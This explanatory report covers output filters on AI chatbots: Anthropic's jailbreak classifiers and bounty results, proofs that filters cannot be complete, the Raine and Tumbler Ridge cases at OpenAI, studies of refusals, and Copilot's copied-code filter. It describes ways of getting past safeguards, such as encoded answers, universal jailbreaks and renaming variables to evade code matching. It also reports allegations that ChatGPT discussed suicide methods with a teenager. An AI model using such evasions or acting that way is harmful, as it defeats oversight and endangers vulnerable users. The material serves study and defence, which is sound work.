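The exchange classifier also held up better in a new bounty programme. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the two-classifier system and 2 in the exchange classifier, though they made about three times as many attempts on the older system. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier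 did so, and it took 100 hours. The improvement required 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes computing. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a small classifier selects what a larger one rechecks. A flag from the small classifier only triggers the recheck, so the provider can set that classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly every known attack.

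The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further, and the whole system used 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Attackers found vulnerabilities in the two systems at almost exactly the same rate. Most of the remaining compute went to the first check, so the researchers then looked for one that needed less.

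### A probe on the model's own activations

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model has to compute them anyway in order to write. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sum zₜ is a logit, and the function σ turns it into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation a probe needs on Gemma 3, an open model family from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

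The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score unfinished ones. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, after which one stays harmless (label 0) and the other describes a dangerous procedure (label 1). If training penalises every token equally, it pushes the probe to score the shared paragraph 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The total penalty for a score of p, −log p − log(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to treat a harmless paragraph as quite suspicious. The Qwen team dealt with a similar problem by working out where the harm began in each answer. Anthropic kept the whole-exchange labels and changed the training in two ways.

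One change is to average the logits over the latest M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) × (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)

The researchers found that averaging over M = 16 tokens worked best. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −3.25, so the single high value doesn't cause a flag. The deployed system instead uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

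The other change is to weight the penalties by how harmful each position looks to the probe:

loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Both sums run over the positions that have a full window of M tokens. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose an exchange has only two positions, with an averaged logit of −4 in the harmless opening and 3 in the later part. The weights are then about 0.001 and 0.999. If the exchange is harmful, the low score for the opening adds almost nothing to the loss, which is about 0.05. With equal weights the loss would be about 2.03, nearly all of it from the opening, even though the probe scored that part correctly. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and because it carries nearly all the weight, the loss is about 3.05. This heavy penalty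 suits streaming, where one false alarm ends the answer. Because the weights always add up to 1, giving a harmful exchange low scores throughout still produces a large loss.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose attempts were not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and nearly as well as its large one, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

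Combining the probe with the large classifier gave the best results. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, which fits Yang's finding that different kinds of checks share fewer errors. The researchers chose the weights for each pair of checks using the same attacks on which they reported results, which would normally make the combination look better than it is. Here it made little difference, because equal weights did almost as well.

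In the final system, the probe scores every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × (probe logit) + 0.45 × (classifier logit)

A probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −4 give a combined score of −0.7, so a strongly negative classifier logit can clear an exchange that the probe flagged.

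### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare their version of the older design with its three successors. The table shows computing power as a percentage of what the older safeguard uses, not of what running Claude uses.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
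| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade.

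The final system reduces refusals by less than the paper's own comparison suggests. The paper compares the system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but that figure came from a different constitution and different thresholds. When Cunningham and colleagues built the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of requests. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Its rate, one request in 2,000, comes from a month of traffic from December 2025, during which the classifier ran in the background. Since harmful requests are rare, many of those refusals could be mistakes.

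The vulnerability rates are based on very small counts. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that seeing the prompt helps. The ranking among the three could easily be due to chance.

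The conditions also changed between rows, starting with the Claude models that the systems protected. For the last two rows, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000 while paying less for attacks that answered only a few questions. The extra information should have helped the attackers, but the lower payments for partial successes may have discouraged them from reporting those.

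In the bounty programme, nobody found an attack on the cascade that got answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme measures what its participants can find for the money on offer, and a state or a well-funded group could spend far more. All the tests also concern weapons that can cause mass casualties, a subject where a provider can reasonably block whole areas of practical advice. The results may not carry over to hacking, where defenders and criminals often need the same information.

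### OpenAI's two-tier monitors for biology

OpenAI also screens content in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its safeguards for ChatGPT's agent and GPT-5 begin with a fast classifier that decides whether the content concerns biology, and only content that does goes to a monitor that takes more compute. Anthropic's first check instead looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

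Recognising a subject is easier than recognising danger, so a small topic classifier can catch nearly all ordinary biology. The second monitor then has to check all of it, including students' homework, which makes the design expensive for a service with many scientific users. The design can also miss a dangerous exchange that doesn't look like biology, because the more capable monitor never checks it. Anthropic's probe can let harmless biology through without a second check, but it has to detect danger, the harder task, with very little computing. Neither company has published a test of both designs against the same attackers, so there is no good evidence on which is safer.

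### What the impossibility proofs establish

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter of this kind can be complete. They start from Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can always decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being malicious. A filter that has to judge every program a model might write would need such a procedure. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though virus detection remains hard in practice.

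Their second argument covers outputs of limited length. They assume that a model can rewrite its answer using any reversible transformation the user specifies, and that a transformed answer is as harmful as the original if the user can reverse it. If a filter allows some texts and forbids others, some reversible transformation turns forbidden texts into allowed ones. Any allowed text might therefore be a transformed version of a forbidden one, and a filter can't rule this out from the text alone, without information about which transformations the user knows. It must therefore either forbid everything, which is the only safe option, or allow everything.

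The disguised answers that got past Anthropic's output classifier are a practical example of this argument. An exchange classifier avoids part of the problem, because the prompt often contains the information needed to interpret the answer. Glukhov and colleagues would reply that predicting the effect of arbitrary instructions in a prompt brings back the problem with programs. They also assume that disguising answers doesn't make a model less accurate, but two real attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy by a third to more than half. More capable models may lose less accuracy, so this protection could weaken over time.

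Pieces that are harmless on their own can also add up to something harmful, as an agent's tool calls can, and a user can gather them in separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, which means limiting access and monitoring users as well as using filters.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach a related conclusion. They start with filters on prompts. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing to solve. If such puzzles exist, one can construct a model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. It is realistic to assume that the filter is much faster, because a filter as large as the model would be expensive and would raise the question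 of whether the filter itself could be trusted.

Their theorem about outputs is stronger in one respect because it also covers filters with more computing power than the model. They show that for every model, there is a second model of similar speed and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. Filters that can rewrite prompts as well as reject them also fail for some models.

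These theorems show that troublesome models can exist, not that Claude is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum contract in 2016. Their output theorem also depends on harm being hard to recognise, and they say that an output filter is easy to build when it isn't. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much easier to recognise, which is one reason Anthropic's results in this field can be good without contradicting the theorem.

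Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe, particularly if they have no access to its weights and internal workings. Anthropic's probe uses the model's internal workings, so their theorems don't rule out that it could succeed where other filters fail, though the theorems don't prove that it will.

The proofs show that a provider can't promise to catch every harmful answer from every possible model, but not how often a particular filter fails or how much work an attacker needs to get past it. The bounty programmes measure that work, but only for certain people over a limited period, and a better attack could still succeed where theirs failed. A provider's practical aim is to make attacks slow and difficult enough that other safeguards have time to act.

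### Filters in late 2026

By October 2026, automated systems had become much better than bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. The company wanted to prepare for attackers as capable as state-sponsored teams. It then compared the system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

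The comparison ranks attacks against each other but doesn't give a failure rate for the classifiers. Still, it makes the earlier human tests less reassuring, including the 1,736 hours spent on the probe system, because an attacker with similar tools could search far more in the same time. Anthropic can also use these tools to look for weaknesses before others do and train its next classifiers on the weaknesses it finds.

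A classifier also has to be running to block anything. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers checked no traffic from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing.

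This failure, like the bug that sent 128 extra tokens, came from the surrounding software, not from inaccurate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that such faults can be as damaging as a jailbreak. The missing records made it worse, because nobody could look for misuse without going back to the raw conversations.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in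 new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the training delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

A filter that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one, because the answers it misses are more dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. In an earlier report on its protections against weapons misuse, Anthropic acknowledged that setting a precise numerical target for them is difficult, partly because nobody knows how much AI would help someone make such a weapon. The company will therefore have to rely partly on its own judgement to decide when the classifiers are good enough for releases to resume.

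## ChatGPT and users at risk: what a provider does after a flag

When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags an answer, the system stops writing it. Other flags have no effect. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that a moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and that no conversation ever ended as a result. If they are right, detection mostly worked, but OpenAI did too little in response to protect him.

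A provider can respond to a flag in at least nine ways, which differ mainly in how soon they take effect and whether the provider can undo them.

| Intervention | When it takes effect | Can the provider undo it? | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | Before the user sees it | Yes | A missing or late answer |
| Stop it midway | While the model is writing | Yes, by starting again | Half an answer |
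| Retract it | After the user has seen it | It can restore the text | Confusion, loss of a useful answer |
| Replace it with a safer answer | Before or after display | Yes | A vaguer answer than the user needed |
| Pass the chat to another model | At the next reply | Yes | A slower reply, a change of tone |
| Warn, or show a helpline | Within seconds | Mostly, since the user can ignore it | Irritation, or a feeling of being judged |
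| End the chat | At once | Yes, if the user can start another | Loss of support in the middle of a conversation |
| Ban the account | Minutes to days later | Yes, on appeal | Loss of the service |
| Tell parents or police | Hours to days later | No | Loss of privacy, perhaps a police visit |

The fastest interventions have to be automatic, because no person can review an answer in the second before it appears. Most of their mistakes do little harm, and the user can rephrase and try again. Wrongly reporting someone to the police does far more damage, but a report can usually wait until somebody has read the conversation. Providers can also combine automatic action with human review, withholding an answer immediately and deciding about the account later.

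### Retracting an answer that is already on screen

Retraction is easiest to observe in Chinese chat services, which have to enforce political censorship. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested DeepSeek and four competitors during one week in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked every service each question five times. Sometimes a service generated part or all of an answer and then replaced it with an error message.

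The blocks often came late. Ablove and colleagues found that blocked answers from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen were, on average, nearly as long as complete ones, so a user who reads quickly may learn most of what the operator wanted to hide.

The services also blocked answers much less consistently than prompts. Four of them blocked exactly the same Chinese-language prompts in all five runs. Counting each service separately, Ablove and colleagues found 349 queries whose answers a service blocked at least once, but they saw a block in all five runs for only 29 of them. Random sampling probably explains part of this difference, since the prompt stays the same from run to run but the answer doesn't. An output filter can therefore work as intended and still seem arbitrary to the user.

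Retraction can also remove text that isn't dangerous. Chinese rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that the law forbids, so operators filter output to comply. The same software would remove instructions for making a weapon if the operator gave it a different policy.

DeepSeek's models also censor even without an external filter. *R1dacted* (2025) tested an earlier model, V3, on 10,030 prompts that the company's R1 model censors, and V3 censored about 13% of them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, more of the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning than in the answer. Reasoning tends to restate the question, so some gap would probably appear on any subject. Still, users have no easy way to notice a fact that the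 model left out, whereas they can see when a service retracts an answer.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died on 11 April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes about seven months of conversations with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. These allegations are not court findings.

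The parents say that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image. It allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The family's later *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that they tracked his decline without stopping it.

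The 377 flags were on messages Adam wrote, so they are little evidence of how well the software could recognise a harmful answer from ChatGPT. The output-side safeguard missing in this case was a change to ChatGPT's replies.

It isn't clear when the scores were calculated. The parents present them as a record that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but they also attribute at least one score to the Moderation API, which outside developers can run. If the parents' lawyers produced the scores afterwards from the chat history, they would show what OpenAI's software could detect, but not what information the company had while Adam was alive.

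A high score also reflects only the classifier's confidence that a message concerns self-harm, so a message from a recovering patient or a worried friend could score just as highly. The rise in weekly flags may have been better evidence of danger than any one score. A classifier that scores messages one at a time also can't use earlier ones as context, so it can miss obvious danger. The last photograph that Adam uploaded, a few hours before he died, allegedly scored 0%, although earlier messages made its meaning plain.

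OpenAI's own tests point to a similar weakness in the model. The complaint cites the company's published results, in which GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when the tests had several turns of conversation.

The parents argue that OpenAI could have ended the chats because ChatGPT already does this when users ask for copyrighted text. But in each of their examples, ChatGPT only declines a single request, and in one it then offers to help with something else. The examples show that OpenAI could reliably block particular content, which matters for the allegations about methods, but they don't show that ChatGPT had a feature for closing a conversation.

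OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death and that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

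Both accounts of ChatGPT's behaviour could be accurate. The parents' own account includes replies that suggested getting help and then continued the conversation. If so, the system did intervene, but it kept using the mildest option even after it had failed many times.

### Rerouting, parental controls and age prediction

The parents asked the court for stronger measures: mandatory age checks, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI has since adopted versions of the first two but has generally tried to keep distressed users talking.

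When the family sued OpenAI, ChatGPT already pointed users to helplines and suggested breaks during long sessions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The company was considering one-click messages to friends, relatives or emergency services, and a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through the chatbot. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a conversation is, and said that, to respect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

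In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to slower models that reason before they answer. It also introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent if the company's reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. In January 2026, it started estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, to apply its protections for teenagers to accounts that probably belong to minors. This additional classifier also makes errors, which temporarily remove some features for adults it mistakes for minors and leave some minors without the protections.

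In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million users. It also reported that, on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grader judged 91% of an updated GPT-5's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test. The results measure the quality of the answers and do not show whether the people who received them were any safer.

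An October 2025 California law, SB 243, now requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to report on how they do so.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI treats threats to other people differently, and in one such case it acted on a flag. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that monitoring tools had flagged chats describing gun violence, so the monitoring again covered what the user wrote.

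O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who decided whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

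Some employees disagreed at the time, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is an interested party because it is the law firm that represents the Raine family, but it cites press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the chats and that some wanted to contact the police. It also cites OpenAI's explanation that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

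The ban also ended OpenAI's view of what the user was writing on that account. The shooter had a second account, which the company's system for spotting returning offenders missed. OpenAI found it only after the shooter's name became public.

O'Leary describes looser rules for referrals, under which OpenAI can treat a risk as imminent even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It had made some of these changes before the attack, and O'Leary says OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it now.

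That statement is an admission about the old threshold, but it doesn't establish that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Eight months before the shooting, the police would still have needed grounds to act on conversations that OpenAI's reviewers hadn't considered an imminent threat. Survivors and victims' families have taken the matter to court. The New York Times (2026) counted seven lawsuits in April and another 30 in one week around the start of September, with the survivors arguing that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account.

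### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify deception as the main charge. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also allege that some guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI collected children's data without doing enough to find out which users were children.

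The Raine family has to connect a defect in ChatGPT to one death, but a state that sues over misleading claims can compare what OpenAI promised about its safeguards with how the product behaved. OpenAI could therefore still be liable over a safeguard that works most of the time if it had implied that the safeguard always works.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Two months before the suits, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter guardrails and parental controls. The states' claims, like those in the Raine case, remain allegations.

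### How people respond to refusals and referrals

Ending more conversations stops harmful answers, but it also has other effects that make the choice harder. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied these effects in *Beyond the Single Turn*. They surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them.

Several users experienced a refusal as the loss of a relationship. One felt ashamed of having apparently said something inappropriate. Another became angry and sad, and compared it to losing a friend. Some refusals rested on a misunderstanding. ChatGPT told one man to see a doctor after he mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he grew older, and he began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said. A fourth user switched to another company's chatbot after ChatGPT refused, which may leave a person with weaker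 safeguards.

Users also had mixed reactions to crisis line referrals. One disabled user avoided the American 988 line because she feared losing her privacy and having police sent to her home. But the man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened earlier. The advice was easier for him to follow because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

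The professionals generally supported referrals. They recognised that being given only a phone number can feel like being hung up on, but thought it too risky to let a chatbot handle a crisis. On a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, professionals gave example refusals an average rating of 4.07, and users gave them 3.64. Ratings varied far more within each group than between the two averages, so the difference is weak evidence that the groups disagreed. Both groups expected refusals to help more in the long term than in the moment, but they were judging written scenarios, and nobody followed real users to test this.

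The sample was small, American and self-selected, and most of the scenarios came from online posts, where people tend to describe bad experiences. The study therefore can't establish how often refusals cause harm, but it does give specific reasons why a referral might fail.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger and more controlled experiment on the wording of refusals. They gave 480 people ambiguous questions to put to a chatbot, along with an innocent or malicious motive to imagine. The chatbot answered in full or in one of four other ways: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, or a general answer without usable details. Flat refusals produced the worst reactions. General answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the other two approaches fell in between.

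Participants liked full answers best even when their imagined motive was malicious, so a provider can't use user satisfaction as a measure of safety. The participants were role-playing in single exchanges, and none of the results come from people in crisis.

The two studies conflict on one point. Zheng and colleagues define the general answer as deliberately vague, with no sign that the model is holding anything back. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues had come to prefer blunt refusals because she could recognise them. She found that softer ones blended into the chatbot's usual voice and made it harder to know what was going on. A vague reply may please people in a brief experiment but still erode a daily user's trust. OpenAI's rerouting could have the same drawback if users notice a change of voice and don't know why.

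### When a stronger intervention is worth its cost

The choice of intervention depends on how likely the danger is and on how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a person really is in danger, B the harm that an intervention prevents if so, and C the harm it does if not. Intervening is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that showing a helpline prevents 50 units of harm on average when someone is at risk and causes 1 unit of annoyance when they aren't. The provider should then show it whenever p, the probability that the user is at risk, is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a police visit prevents 80 units of harm and a mistaken one causes 20, the threshold is 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one flag can justify a helpline message but not a call to the police.

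Reaching 20% is hard when very few people are dangerous. A service might have 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning a serious attack. If its reviewers report 40 of them and wrongly report 1 in every 100,000 other users, or about 5,000 people, fewer than 1% of the reports are correct. To reach 20%, the reviewers could make only 160 wrong reports, or about one for every 3 million users. Looser criteria like those OpenAI adopted after Tumbler Ridge will catch some people the old ones missed, but will probably also send the police to more people who were venting or writing fiction.

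The loss of privacy adds to C even when nobody calls the police. A person has to read intimate conversations to decide whether a flag is right, and users who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot. Some would talk to a friend or a doctor instead, but several people in Tang and colleagues' study had turned to chatbots because they distrusted professional care or couldn't get it.

These harms are a reason for caution about bans and reports, but they don't justify repeating a mild intervention indefinitely. B depends on whether the intervention works. If a user has ignored dozens of helpline messages while the flags become more frequent, another message will probably prevent very little and p has gone up, both of which favour a stronger step. Refusing to discuss methods does little harm to an innocent user, so a provider can do that at a low threshold while the rest of the conversation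 continues.

The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed work roughly this way. One described asking a patient about plans, intent and access to means, and becoming more concerned with each answer. Such questions improve the estimate of p before anyone has to choose a drastic intervention, and users in the study also wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. A chatbot can ask these questions at any hour, but it still has to interpret the replies correctly. The professionals also doubted that a chatbot could repair its relationship with a user it had alarmed by calling for help, as a therapist can try to do with a patient.

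## GitHub Copilot's filter for copied code

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. During an early trial, it suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a standard legal text that had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data, according to GitHub (2021). A prompt filter couldn't have prevented this, because an empty file contains nothing to flag. Reciting a licence is harmless, but a model can recite other people's code in the same way, and the code's owners may require credit or restrict its use.

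A classifier like Llama Guard wouldn't help either, because it classifies text by meaning, and copied code looks like any other code. To find a copy, the system has to compare the suggestion with existing code.

### What the filter compares

According to GitHub's documentation, the filter compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with an index of all public repositories (projects) on GitHub.com. The GitHub executive Salva writes in *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot* that a match must be at least 65 lexemes long, or about 150 characters. A lexeme is a single name, number or symbol, so "x = 5" has three. The filter ignores spaces and tabs. According to GitHub (2023), the search has only 10 to 20 milliseconds to run, so that suggestions still appear as the programmer types.

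The index leaves out private repositories and code published outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so the filter can miss recent code and match code that its owner has since deleted.

Users or their organisations choose what happens after a match. In Block mode, Copilot discards the suggestion and tries the next one. GitHub introduced this option in June 2022 but acknowledged in *Preview* (2022) that blocking doesn't suit every use. In Allow mode, Copilot shows the suggestion and lists the matching files with any licence it finds. In GitHub's sample log for FizzBuzz, a common programming exercise, one matching file has a GPL-3.0 licence and the other has none that Copilot could identify. For suggestions in the editor, Copilot lists matches only after the programmer accepts the suggestion, and it doesn't check suggestions the programmer has altered.

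The list shows where the code occurs, but not who wrote it first. Matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences, so the programmer may still not know whom to credit.

Block mode also doesn't cover every product. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent, which writes code unattended, ignores the Block setting and highlights matches in its session log instead. This is less dangerous than letting an agent delete files before a check finishes, since a programmer can remove copied code later, but the programmer has to read the log to find it.

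The setting also affects customers' legal protection. Salva explains that GitHub will defend business customers against copyright claims over unmodified suggestions if they have turned on Block. GitHub later extended this protection to those who use Allow mode and comply with the licences it lists.

### How often Copilot repeats public code

According to GitHub's documentation, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. They are rare in an existing program, where the surrounding code steers the model towards something specific, and much more common in a new or nearly empty file.

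GitHub's 2021 study shows in more detail what the matches contain. It examined the 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot made to nearly 300 employees in their daily work. An automatic search found 473 suggestions, about 0.1%, that shared at least 60 consecutive words or symbols with the training data. Removing near-repeats left 185. Of these, 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or common ways of doing a simple job. The remaining 41, labelled "recitations" in the study, amount to about one for every ten weeks that an employee used Copilot. All 41 matched at least ten files, and 35 matched more than a hundred.

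By this count, more than three-quarters of the distinct matches weren't meaningful copying. A filter that blocks every match therefore also blocks useful code that many programmers would have written independently. The employees received about 1,150 suggestions per week of use, so even a 1% match rate would mean only about 11 matches a week. Blocking those would do little harm if Copilot has another suggestion ready.

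### Looking up short runs of code

GitHub hasn't published its exact matching method, but a common approach is to split text into short overlapping runs of tokens and look each one up. If each name or symbol counts as one token, the line "return price * quantity + tax ;" has seven tokens, which make four runs of four.

| Run | Original line | After renaming "quantity" to "count" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return price * quantity` | `return price * count` |
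| 2 | `price * quantity +` | `price * count +` |
| 3 | `* quantity + tax` | `* count + tax` |
| 4 | `quantity + tax ;` | `count + tax ;` |

If the original line is in the index, all four runs on the left match and none on the right do, although the two lines do the same thing. Real filters require longer matches, but a variable usually occurs many times in a program. If one occurs at least every 20 lexemes, renaming it leaves only unchanged stretches of fewer than 20 lexemes, well below Copilot's minimum of 65.

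A compact index for such runs is the Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the software feeds it into several hash functions, which each turn the run into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the run was never added. If all are 1, the run is probably in the index, though other runs may have set those bits by chance. The false positive rate is approximately

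(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

where n is the number of stored runs, m the number of bits and k the number of hash functions. With 10 bits for each run and 7 hash functions, it is about 0.8%. The software can reduce false matches further by requiring several overlapping runs in a row to match.

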